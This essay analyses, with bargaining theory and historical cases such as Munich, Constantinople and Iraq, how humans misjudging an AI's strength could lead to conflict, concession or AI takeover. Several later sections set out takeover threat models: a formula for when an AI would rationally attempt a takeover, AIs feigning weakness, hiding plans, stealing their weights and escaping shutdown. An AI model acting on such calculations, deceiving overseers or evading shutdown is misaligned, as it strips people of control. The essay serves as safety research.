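| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
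| Date when AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers thought extreme, was also slightly too fast, with real progress running at 70% to 90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

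These forecasts are not independent evidence, because a single wrong guess about the pace of AI progress could explain many of the misses. Progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and other forecasters may have done the same. Todd also misread benchmark scores by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, although it is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%.

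Scoring a forecast too early can exaggerate its error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes an earlier guess that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours early that year, which made the guess look far too low. But the best figure METR reported in November was 27 hours. The original guess may therefore have been good, although METR had changed its tasks by then, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

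Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to cause no large change in GDP or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, argues that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but that AI has not yet transformed the world as others predicted. That could change quickly, but so far it has been easier to overestimate AI's effects on the world than its performance on tests.

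### People have also overrated AI they were using

The best-known evidence of overestimation comes from a METR trial published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with it. Even after finishing, they still believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

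The programmers used early-2025 AI tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to speed up a program for training AI models. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Everyone had AI help, so the pilot measured how much better the newer model was, but not how much time either model saved compared with working alone.

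By then, some experts had made the opposite mistake and underestimated AI's usefulness. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. However, Naam cites two economists who think higher spending explains much of the acceleration. If METR is right, its team underestimated AI within about a year of showing that programmers overestimated it.

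People can also overrate a model if they accept its results without checking them. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to succeed until METR found that their gains were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Humans in a dispute with an AI might have little time for such checks and could not repeat the conflict to see whether a result was noise.

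### Which way would humans err in a dispute with an AI?

Todd's record is good evidence about forecasting, but humans in a dispute would be judging an AI that already existed. A forecaster can know exactly what today's models can do and still be wrong about how fast they will improve. Once the new model arrives, people can test it instead of relying on the forecast.

Many people will not look at the new tests, though, and could keep making the same error because their impressions of AI are old. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a leader whose idea of AI is six months out of date is picturing a system with about a third of the current horizon, or a tenth if the idea is a year out of date. People outside the AI companies may also be judging by public models when the companies have stronger unreleased ones. Officials who rely on such impressions would probably underrate an AI's capability,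 as Goldstein expects, even if they have no prejudice against AI.

People who work with an AI every day are less likely to have an outdated view of its abilities, but the 2025 trial shows that they can still overrate it. They may also use it mostly for tasks it does well. Someone who has watched a model solve math problems might assume that it is equally good at strategy, where its abilities are much harder to check.

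None of these studies asked people who would win a conflict between humans and an AI, so their support for Goldstein's prediction that humans will underrate AIs is limited to capability. Someone who underrates an AI's programming skill could still overrate its chance of winning by assuming that a takeover requires mostly programming. The two mistakes might even cancel out, leaving the estimate of p roughly correct.

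Whether an AI's demands lead to conflict or concession could depend heavily on who decides how to respond. Company leaders have slightly overestimated AI progress, while superforecasters and the public have greatly underestimated it. If the same pattern held for estimates of an AI's strength, company executives might concede to an AI that elected leaders would risk fighting.

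## When people have misjudged a rival's strength, did they fight or give way?

No leader has yet had to choose between fighting an AI and conceding to it, but governments have often faced that choice with rivals whose strength they did not know. Their record is an imperfect guide to AI because states have past wars to learn from and face human opponents whose motives they partly understand. Still, the record shows what people do when they misjudge a rival's strength with real stakes.

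### Does uncertainty go with war?

Researchers cannot directly measure how unsure one government was about another's army, so they measure something they expect to accompany that uncertainty. Reed (2003), in *Information, Power, and War*, used the balance of power between two states. If one side is far stronger, a secret about its forces hardly changes the odds of winning, but between equals the same secret could decide a war. Reed found that conflict becomes more likely as two states approach equal power, as this argument predicts. However, equal states might also fight more for other reasons, and political scientists still disagree about whether equality or a large imbalance is more likely to start a militarised dispute (*Power, Parity, and Place*, 2025).

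Other researchers use a leader's time in office as a measure of uncertainty. Game Theory 101's *Leaders, Uncertainty, and Tenure* explains that rivals have had less time to gather intelligence about a new leader. This measure probably reflects doubts about the leader's willingness to fight better than doubts about the army's strength.

Allies matter too, because they can change who would win. *Domestic uncertainty, third-party resolve, and international conflict* examined disputes from 1920 to 2001. Rivals were more likely to clash after a change in the domestic coalition supporting a third state's leader, but only when that state was allied with just one of the rivals. The effect was strongest when the third state was not a democracy. After such a change, the rivals presumably knew less about whether the ally would join a war.

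The political scientists Kaplow and Gartzke tried to measure uncertainty about military strength itself. According to Fey's *Learning to Fight* (2015), they found preliminary support for the idea that conflict falls when uncertainty does. Their later article, *The Determinants of Uncertainty in International Relations* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2021), notes that earlier research offers little guidance on where such uncertainty comes from. This makes it hard to rule out that something else causes both the uncertainty and the wars.

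A 2016 study of disputes between states reached the opposite conclusion. It found that states start fewer conflicts when the outcome is harder to predict, and argued that uncertainty makes leaders cautious. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes the method. The researchers divided the world into five regions. For each conflict, they counted as possible participants the states in the region, the major powers and the neighbours of either side. (Gibilisco and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Uzonyi and Wells for a similar view, but that paper is about how long civil wars last.)

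These findings can both be right. The 2016 study measured how unpredictable a war would be for everyone, which resembles the case where neither humans nor the AI knows how strong the AI is. In the earlier example, two sides in that position could settle. Reed's argument is about information that only one side has. The statistics therefore give some support to the claim that hidden strength causes war, but none to the broader claim that all uncertainty does.

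Leaders who feel too certain may be more dangerous than leaders who know they are unsure. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub measured how certain American officials sounded in over 850 declassified texts from 44 Cold War crises. Overly precise estimates were most common when diplomats did not help make them and when leaders had no combat experience. In those conditions, greater certainty could make war more likely. This fits Goldstein's worry about leaders who put their chance of beating an AI at 100%.

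Gibilisco and colleagues warn against inferring too much from these correlations, because states choose how much to learn about their own strength. If states with more to lose from war also run more secret tests, they would hold more private information but might still fight less. Private information would then correlate with peace, even if it made each crisis more dangerous.

Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that the rationalist theory itself limits how well anyone can predict war. If an outsider could see from public facts that two states were about to fight, the states could see it too and could adjust their terms to avoid it. That leaves only causes of war that nobody could observe in advance.

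### Cannon before and after Constantinople

One way around the measurement problem is to find an event that suddenly made a rival's strength easier to judge. Tchaouchev's *Learning When to Fight* (2025), which shares its main title with the paper by Gibilisco and colleagues, identifies one in the fifteenth century. This case is probably the closest historical parallel to a new and unproven power like AI.

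Europeans had used cannon since 1326, but for a century the guns were less effective than catapults. By the early 1440s, better gunpowder and longer barrels let gunsmiths make cannon that could break through castle walls, but many commanders did not realise it. Christine de Pizan, one of the few military writers to discuss cannon, thought that taking a strong castle would require 248 of them, about as many as the whole kingdom of France owned in the 1450s. A few rulers, including the Duke of Burgundy and the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, were much more optimistic about what cannon could do.

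In 1453 Mehmed captured Constantinople after a siege of 53 days. His army fired over 5,000 projectiles from up to 70 cannon at walls that no besieger had breached in a thousand years. The guns were no more advanced than those in Western Europe, and European gunsmiths had cast some of them. But the Ottomans used them in a new way, aiming several at the same point and firing continuously so that the defenders had no time to make repairs. People who had inspected the guns would have known their capability, meaning what each one could do, but not their combined strength, which was enough to take the city.

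Tchaouchev hypothesizes that detailed accounts of the siege of Constantinople brought attackers and defenders closer to agreement about who would win, so more towns surrendered without a siege. Since news travelled slowly, sieges should have declined first in places near the city. To test this, he collected records of 357 sieges in Western and Central Europe between 1443 and 1463, requiring at least two sources for each. He assigned the sieges to Catholic dioceses and used medieval shipping costs to estimate the cost of travelling from Constantinople to each diocese.

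He then compared the change in sieges after 1453 between dioceses that were cheap to reach and dioceses that were expensive to reach. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any fixed difference between dioceses and any change that affected all of them equally. In his preferred version, he also compares dioceses within the same state in the same year, and controls for how many towns and castles each had and whether it lay on a trade route.

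The estimates below show how much sieges declined in a diocese whose travel cost was one standard deviation (about 30% of the average cost) lower.

| Comparison | Five years before and after 1453 | Ten years before and after 1453 |
|---|---|---|
| All dioceses | 53% fewer | 50% fewer |
| Dioceses in the same state, with other controls | 94% fewer | 80% fewer |

The 94% amounts to about 0.9 fewer sieges per diocese over five years. It is probably too large to take literally, since few dioceses in the same state would have differed so much in travel cost, and only 73 dioceses had any sieges in that period. The 80% figure is less secure because it loses statistical significance when Tchaouchev leaves out the countries most affected by the end of the Hundred Years' War.

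Italy is the most obvious source of doubt. The war over who would rule Milan produced 36 of the sieges, more than any other named conflict in the data, and ended in 1454 when the Italian states made peace at Lodi. Northern Italy was also relatively easy to reach from Constantinople. Comparing dioceses within the same state removes much of this problem, which may be why Tchaouchev prefers that comparison.

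The timing also doesn't fit the theory neatly. News of Constantinople's fall reached London within about three months, so the explanation works only if details about the guns travelled much more slowly. Tchaouchev gives some evidence that they did, such as the fact that Greek refugees did not reach England until 1455.

Later sieges fit his account. In 1464 an army outside Bamburgh Castle, in northern England, displayed its guns and threatened to execute a member of the garrison for every shot it had to fire at the walls. The defenders surrendered only after the first volley, which spared both sides a long siege.

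The study shows that sieges became less common after a public demonstration of cannon. Tchaouchev argues from historical documents that uncertainty about cannon had caused more sieges before 1453, but the study does not test this. War itself did not become less common near Constantinople. He suggests that defenders who now expected to lose a siege marched out to fight in the open, where the slow, inaccurate guns were less useful. If humans and an AI agreed about who would win one kind of contest, such as a fight over computer networks, the weaker side might likewise choose another kind instead of conceding.

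Some demonstrations also fail to persuade. The French used artillery in their rapid reconquest of Normandy and Gascony from England between 1449 and 1453, but Tchaouchev found no similar fall in sieges near either region. The fortifications there were weaker, and people could credit the French victories to a larger army and a new alliance with Burgundy. If a country won a war with the help of AI, observers might find it just as hard to tell how much the AI had contributed.

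### Three rivals who looked stronger than they were

Underestimating a strong rival tends to lead to a fight, as it did when the United States underestimated China in Korea in 1950. In the ultimatum model, overestimating a rival should lead to a larger concession, but the historical results are more varied.

Britain and France came closest to the model in September 1938, when they agreed at Munich to Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Both governments feared the German air force. The head of the French air force had toured German airfields in August and warned that his own planes would last about two weeks in a war. British planners had estimated in 1937 that 60 days of bombing might kill 600,000 people. Bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in all of the Second World War. In September 1938 a senior German air force commander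 reported that his forces could not carry out a decisive air campaign against Britain.

Fey and Ramsay, however, describe Britain as fairly well informed about German arms. Britain's worst mistake was to overestimate what bombers would do to cities, which in the model is an error more about the cost of a conflict than about who would win. British planners thought they could win a long war if the country survived the first blow. Overestimating the cost of a conflict pushes a government towards concession, just as overestimating a rival does.

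Historians dispute how much this fear mattered. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told his cabinet that he had flown over London and imagined a German bomber following the same course. But he also believed Hitler's aims were limited, and many people in Britain thought the Sudeten Germans had a reasonable claim. Memories of the First World War made any new war unpopular. Chamberlain might have made the same deal even with an accurate estimate of German air power, and he may have used the bombers to argue for a policy he already preferred.

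It is also unclear whether Britain and France conceded more than they had to. They gained a year to build fighters and radar stations, but lost a Czechoslovak army with strong border defences, and Germany later seized that army's weapons. The concession was easier to make because most of the immediate loss fell on Czechoslovakia, which had no seat at the talks. People negotiating with an AI might also find it easier to give up what belongs to others.

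The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tried to exploit a similar fear. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite in 1957, he claimed that his factories were mass-producing missiles. In 1959 he said one factory had made 250 in a year. American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. By September 1961, partly because of satellite photographs, it had reduced its estimate of the number then in place to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably nearer four.

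Khrushchev's bluff about Soviet missile strength won him very little. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months to withdraw their troops from West Berlin, but the troops stayed. The United States could already devastate the Soviet Union with bombers, so even Americans who believed the Soviets were ahead in missiles had little reason to give way. Instead, the United States built more missiles. It eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 submarines armed with Polaris missiles, which left the Soviet Union further behind than it had been before the bluff.

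Fear of Soviet missiles does not fully explain that build-up. President Kennedy's defence secretary said in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the expansion continued with support from the armed forces and Congress. Arming can also be dangerous. The political scientist Susan Sample found in 1997 that 26% of disputes between major states ended in war if the two were in an arms race, compared with 8% otherwise. States that expect a war are more likely to arm, so the arms races may not have caused the difference. In 1962, the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness it had hidden with its claims, and it came close to nuclear war with the United States.

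Iraq shows that overestimating a rival can also lead to an attack. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found no stockpiles of these weapons and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein had denied having the weapons but had also obstructed inspectors for years. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react.

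American leaders did not think Iraq could win the war, but they overestimated its weapons and, above all, what it might be able to do once it had a nuclear bomb. The invasion was therefore a preventive attack, meaning one made because the rival is expected to grow stronger. How much the weapons mattered is disputed in this case too, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998.

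Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that when a state can see its rival arming, threatening to attack is enough to stop the rival without a war. But if the rival could arm in secret, the state may attack without conclusive evidence, even when the rival is not arming. They use Iraq as an example. An AI that humans wrongly suspected of secretly gaining strength would face the same risk of attack.

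### What decides how people respond?

The ultimatum model cannot produce Iraq because nothing in it changes with time. A small extension shows how the same overestimate could lead to an attack, a build-up or a concession. Suppose that humans think an AI would win a conflict today with probability 0.2, but will win with probability 0.7 in two years. A conflict at either time would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. Humans have three options:

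- They can attack now, which they expect to be worth 1 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.7.
- They can spend 0.1 on defences that hold the AI's future chance of winning to 0.4. They would then have to offer it 0.3, and would have 0.6 left after paying for the defences.
- They can do nothing now and concede 0.6 later, which leaves them with 0.4.

Humans attack if they expect a conflict to reduce their own payoff by 0.1. If they expected it to reduce their payoff by 0.5, attacking would be worth only 0.3, and they would build defences instead. If defences would not work either, they would wait and concede. The mistake could be the same in all three cases. If the AI's strength were really going to stay at 0.2, humans could have offered it 0.1 and kept 0.9.

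American leaders attacked Iraq because they expected an easy war. A nuclear war with the Soviet Union would have been a catastrophe, so the United States tried to build more weapons than its rival, which it could afford to do. In 1938, Britain feared German bombers and its new defences were not ready, so it conceded to Germany and continued to rearm.

The three cases suggest that an overestimate leads to concession mainly when people also think that fighting would be terrible and that they have no time to prepare. The cases were chosen because they ended differently, so they cannot show which outcome is most common. An AI that humans overrated but could still switch off with little harm to themselves would be closer to Iraq's position than to Germany's in 1938.

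### Does fighting settle who is stronger?

If the sides fight because they disagree about the AI's chance of winning, the fighting might correct their mistake. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models a war in which the sides learn from the offers they exchange and from the results of battles. A side can make a misleading offer, but it has much less control over who wins a battle. As the results accumulate, the sides' estimates move closer together until they agree well enough to settle. A war caused by hidden strength would then tend to end before either side was completely defeated.

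Fey accepts that this works in the very long run, but shows that a little information can make war more likely. Suppose the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. With no other information, humans offer the AI 0.1, which only AIs with a chance of winning of 0.2 or less accept, so the risk of war is 80%.

Now suppose the two sides fight a skirmish first, and the AI's chance of winning it equals its chance of winning a war. If humans lose, they realise that the AI is probably stronger than they thought and raise their offer to 0.3. But an AI that has just won is likely to be too strong to accept even that, and the risk of war rises to 84%. If humans win, the risk falls to about 67%. A skirmish therefore reduces the risk on average, but raises it half the time. Fey also finds cases in which a larger number of battles is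 almost certain to leave the risk higher than if there had been none.

This may help explain why the evidence from real wars is mixed. Fey notes that a 2008 study by Ramsay, which tested such theories on data about individual battles, found little support for the idea that battle results end wars by giving the sides information. If some battles hasten a settlement and others delay it, their average effect could be close to zero.

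Even when fighting is informative, it may take a long time to reveal enough. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) models a government that makes repeated offers to rebels while the two sides fight. If the rebels' only secret is how much the fighting hurts them, the war ends almost immediately once the government can make offers quickly. The government cannot commit to holding firm after a refusal, so the rebels would wait for a better offer, and the government may as well make that offer at once.

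If only the rebels know how strong they are, the war can last for years. The government does not want to make a generous offer too soon, because weak rebels would accept it too. It would rather keep fighting until it has better evidence that the rebels are strong. If strong rebels are harder to defeat, each month the rebels survive is evidence of their strength. But if weak rebels would survive just as often, the government can learn only from how the rebels respond to its offers.

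Settling is even harder if either side can go back on a deal. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government may then prefer to resume the war and defeat them. Weak rebels expect this, so they refuse such offers. Fearon and Jin find that the government may stop making serious offers for long periods, then suddenly make one that any rebels would accept. They argue that this matches real wars, in which the sides often fight for a long time over incompatible aims before negotiating seriously.

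*Long Wars*, by Baliga and Sjöström (2023), shows that hidden strength can prolong a war even if both sides would keep any deal they made. Their model can put a minimum on how long the fighting lasts. For example, suppose humans are fighting an AI that is equally likely to be weak or strong. Humans collapse at a rate of 20% a year, a weak AI at 40% and a strong AI at 5%. While the fighting continues, each side gets only 30% of the value of what they are fighting over, and both discount the future at 5% a year.

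A strong AI can then expect the equivalent of a 0.72 share by fighting until one side collapses, and humans can expect 0.43. These add up to 1.15, more than there is to divide, so humans will not immediately offer enough to satisfy a strong AI. Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives at least a 40% chance that a strong AI and humans would still be fighting after a year, however quickly they could exchange offers.

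A conflict between humans and an AI might be over much sooner than this. If an AI could disable its opponents' defences in days, the first battle might be the only one, and humans would learn the AI's strength too late to act on it. Slantchev's argument requires a conflict slow and limited enough for the losing side to stop fighting and negotiate while it still has something to offer.

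## How would each error shape an AI takeover?

A conflict that moved too fast for humans to negotiate could end in an AI takeover, in which AIs hold so much power that humans cannot take it back. AIs could seize that power by force, but humans could also concede it under threat or hand it over without any threat.

The table below combines an AI's real strength with what humans believe that strength to be. As in most of the earlier examples, a weak AI would win a conflict with probability 0.3 and a strong one with probability 0.8, and a conflict would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1.

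| AI's real strength | What humans believe | What humans do | What the AI does | Who probably ends up in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | Refuse its terms, or never offer any | Seizes control by surprise | The AI |
| Weak | Strong | Give up computing power, money or authority | Accepts, and grows stronger | The AI, eventually |
| Weak | Strong | Attack first | Fights back and usually loses | Humans, after avoidable losses |
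| Strong | Strong | Concede a large share, or prepare to resist | Accepts, or fights | Mostly the AI |
| Weak | Weak | Offer little, or switch it off | Accepts, or fights and usually loses | Humans |

An overestimated AI has two rows because the same fear can lead humans to give way or to strike first.

### When would an AI attempt a takeover?

Even a strong AI might not try to take over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts the conditions for a rational attempt into three groups. First, the AI must be able to make and carry out long plans, and must consider plans that involve a takeover. Second, it must care about what happens in the world, and over a long enough period for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes gains nothing from seizing power next month. Third, an attempt must look better to the AI than its best peaceful alternative.

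That last comparison depends on five things:

- how much the AI wants what a successful takeover would bring
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how bad it would find failure
- how good its peaceful alternative is.

Carlsmith gives no formula, but we can write one. Let S be the value of success to the AI minus the weight of its objections, F the value of failure, and B the value of the peaceful alternative. An attempt is worthwhile if the AI puts its chance of success above (B - F) / (S - F).

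For example, suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth -1, because humans would delete it and it cares a great deal about that. If peace is worth 0.2, the AI needs a 60% chance of success to justify a takeover attempt. If humans raise the value of peace to 0.5, it needs 75%. If they plan to switch it off anyway, making peace worth 0, it needs only 50%. The bargaining model is the special case in which fighting reduces the AI's payoff by the same amount whether it wins or loses.

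Carlsmith's main complaint about the classic arguments for AI risk is that they assume the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. If it could, its aversion to failure would hardly matter, and an AI that refuses to kill people could choose a plan that doesn't require killing. If the chance of success is well below 1, the AI's goals and scruples matter much more.

The AI makes this comparison using its own estimate of its chances, so a human error matters only through what humans do as a result. The error can affect how good they make the AI's peaceful alternative and how well they prepare for a fight.

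### A strong AI that humans think is weak

Humans who underrate a strong AI see a useful system that mostly does what they ask. They decide when to retrain or replace it, do not think to offer it terms, and have a ready explanation if it misbehaves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe this pattern in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They complain that AI companies have caught models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model) and have dismissed each case by saying that the model was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived. Those explanations may well have been right about those models, but they would sound just as plausible about a strong AI that was holding back.

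Yudkowsky and Soares expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until it is too late for humans to respond. By the time its operators noticed it had escaped, it might be running smaller copies of itself on stolen computers or sheltering in a hostile government's data centre.

It is unclear what humans could do at that point. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no single kill switch exists, because powerful systems run across many machines. Companies are experimenting with layered defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop AI agents and shut off their resources, but researchers do not yet know whether these defences would stop a system designed to evade them.

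### Would humans recognise how they were losing?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would lose to a superhuman AI but can't predict how. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they compare such an AI to the chess engine Stockfish, which will certainly beat a human even though nobody can predict its moves.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* goes further and describes an AI whose solution people might not recognise as a solution even if someone told them about it in advance. They would be like someone from the 11th century looking at an air conditioner's blueprint without knowing the physics that lets it cool a room.

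Another page of the supplement, *A New Way to Discover Optical Illusions*, offers evidence that people have unknown weaknesses. In 2022 Bruno Laeng and colleagues showed that a picture of a black hole that seems to expand makes viewers' pupils widen, as if they were about to enter the dark. Fifty years ago, researchers could have found most such illusions only by luck. But a widened pupil is harmless, so this is weak evidence that people have an undiscovered weakness serious enough to make them lose a conflict.

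The supplement also concedes that people can foresee some unfamiliar technology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* describes a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the information in the world's books would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. Feynman knew that DNA already stored information even more densely. Humans could use the same reasoning to estimate the minimum a strong AI might be able to build. But to refuse its terms safely, they would need to know the maximum it could do, and examples from nature don't establish that limit.

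Even experts can fail to recognise strength when they see it. When the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in 2016, some professionals who analysed the first two games thought Lee had been ahead until late on. A post from the Future of Life Institute suggested that they had misread the board. AlphaGo played to maximise its chance of winning rather than its margin of victory, so that chance could rise steadily while the position still looked even. This explanation was a guess. Lee also won the fourth game, so AlphaGo could be beaten even by people who could not tell how far ahead it was.

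In the bargaining model, humans only need to know p, the AI's chance of winning. A chess player can sensibly resign to Stockfish without understanding its plan, because thousands of games have shown how strong it is. People have never seen an AI fight humanity, so they will probably estimate its chances by trying to imagine how it would win. An AI with methods they cannot imagine will therefore look weak.

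Chess also gives both sides equal pieces. An AI confined to a data centre that humans guard would start with a handicap, and any player can lose if the handicap is large enough.

### Is a surprise seizure a failed negotiation?

Humans cannot negotiate with an opponent they do not know they have. But in the bargaining theory, a seizure still counts as a failure to settle if both sides would have preferred some division to the fight.

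In the running example, humans would have done better by making the generous offer, since they could have kept 0.3 that way and average only 0.1 from the conflict.

The advantage of surprise can rule out such a deal. In the earlier example of feigned weakness, a strong AI could expect 0.85 from attacking unprepared humans, more than the 0.75 they would grant it if they knew its strength. Humans would need to know the AI's strength to make that offer, but knowing it would also let them defend themselves.

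The superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would not settle for less than everything. Humans who understood this might surrender and avoid dying in the fight, if the AI had some reason to spare them. But they would lose control whether they surrendered or fought. The book's main scenario is therefore poor evidence that misjudging an AI causes conflict, since judging it correctly would save humans only if they did so before building it and then chose not to build it.

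Yudkowsky and Soares also make a claim about weaker systems, which do fall within the range Goldstein considers. As AI Frontiers summarises it, even an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius would outcompete humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without breaks. This claim is less certain than the one about superintelligence, because copies need computers and humans would control most of them at first.

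### A weak AI that humans pay too much

Now suppose the AI is weak and humans think it is strong. It may have bluffed, or it may have broken into a few networks and left people to imagine what else it could do. Humans offer 0.7 of what is in dispute when 0.2 would have been enough, and the AI accepts.

This premature concession would leave humans with less and could also make the AI more powerful. An AI can use data centres to run more copies of itself and money to hire people. If it wins a legal right to stay switched on, humans lose their easiest defence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs with only human-level skills could defeat humanity once their numbers and resources rivalled ours. Giving a weak AI a large share of our computing power would help it reach that point, much as the Munich agreement helped Germany acquire Czechoslovakia's weapons.

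Suppose the concession gradually raises the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.8. If humans discover their mistake immediately, they can still fight and expect 0.6, twice the 0.3 that the deal leaves them. Once the AI's chance passes 0.6, they would expect less than 0.3 from fighting and would do better to keep the deal.

When the AI's share reaches 0.8, it equals the share a strong AI would have accepted. Humans conceded because they wrongly believed the AI was strong, and their concession made it strong.

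If fighting would do humans more damage, they have even less time to notice. If they would lose 0.3 in a conflict instead of 0.1, they gain by reversing the concession only until the AI's chance of winning reaches 0.4.

A concession can also provoke a takeover attempt. In Carlsmith's framework, a concession makes peace more attractive to the AI but may make an attempt more likely to succeed. Take the AI that values success at 1 and failure at -1. At first it values peace at 0.2, so it would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 60%. Its chance is 50%, so it does nothing. Humans then give it resources that raise the value of peace to 0.5 and its chance of success to 80%. The threshold is now 75%, so it attempts a takeover.

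Some concessions would carry much less of this risk. Humans could promise to store a model's weights instead of deleting them, or to spend a fixed sum on something the model cared about. Either promise might give the AI a better outcome if it stayed peaceful, without making the AI much stronger.

### A weak AI that humans attack needlessly

The same overestimate could lead humans to attack, as it did in Iraq. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that humans might switch off. In each period, a cooperating AI receives a reward but faces a fixed chance of shutdown, after which it receives nothing. It can instead take a one-time loss to escape human control permanently, and in the model escape always succeeds.

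An AI that values each period 99% as much as the one before, and faces a 1% chance of shutdown per period, expects about 50 periods' worth of reward from cooperating. A takeover is worth 99 periods of reward, minus whatever the AI loses in carrying it out. The AI therefore takes over unless it would lose more than about 49 periods of reward. An AI that cares less about the future will accept a smaller loss. If it values each period only 90% as much as the one before, and the chance of shutdown is 10%, it takes over only if it would lose less than about 3.7 periods of reward.

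Saklakov then lets humans choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down pre-emptively. If the AI would lose nothing by taking over, trust cannot last, because humans expect a betrayal and shut the AI down first. If a takeover would leave the AI worse off, humans can trust it and it can cooperate.

The paper concludes that humans will also strike first if they merely suspect that an AI wants to fight, even if it does not. This is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. The theorem assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, so it does not cover humans who are acting on suspicion.

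The model can easily include humans' doubt about whether the AI will take over. Saklakov only ranks the outcomes, so suppose that trusting a cooperative AI is worth 1 to humans, striking first by shutting it down is worth 0.6 and a takeover is worth 0. Humans then strike first if they think the chance of a takeover is above 40%. But if a takeover would be a catastrophe worth -9, they strike first at anything above 4%. People who overrated the AI enough to put that chance at 5% would strike first, even though they thought the AI was 95% likely to be cooperative.

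A higher risk of shutdown can also lead a peaceful AI to attack. Suppose a weak AI's takeover attempt has a 30% chance of success, and failure leaves it with nothing. If the chance of shutdown is 1% per period, cooperating is worth about 50 periods of reward and an attempt is worth at most 30, so the AI cooperates. If frightened humans raise the chance of shutdown to 10%, cooperating is worth only about 9 periods. The AI will then attempt a takeover unless the attempt itself reduces its reward by more than about 20 periods. Humans would usually win, but they would have created a 30% risk of losing control to an AI that would otherwise have cooperated.

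### When humans judge the AI correctly

If the AI is strong, humans lose control even if they estimate its capability accurately. They can negotiate a surrender, but they keep no more than they would by conceding prematurely to a weak AI, although with a strong AI they have no better option.

Humans gain more if they recognise the AI's strength early. In the example of feigned weakness, preparation reduced a strong AI's chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.5. If humans have time to secure networks and guard power stations, they may be able to resist successfully or at least negotiate much better terms.

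If the AI is weak and humans know it, they can refuse large demands with some confidence. A small concession may still make sense, because even a weak AI would win three conflicts in ten. Successful resistance might be hard to notice, since an AI that expects to lose has little reason to attack. Whether an AI would keep any of these deals is a separate problem.

### What if the AI overrates itself?

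Language models often overestimate their chances on difficult tasks. An AI with the same fault might believe that it had an 80% chance of taking over when the true figure was 30%. It would attack, but seven times in ten it would fail, leaving humans in control and with much better evidence of what AIs can do and are willing to try.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would make good use of this evidence. *Will there be warning shots?*, also from their supplement, argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy takeover attempt, so any visible disaster would come from a much weaker AI. People might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

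The supplement contrasts this with Apollo 1, whose crew of three died in a fire during a launch simulation in 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempted Moon landings succeeded. AI developers usually cannot trace a model's behaviour to a cause so precisely. This limitation matters more for working out how to make AI safe than for deciding whether it is dangerous.

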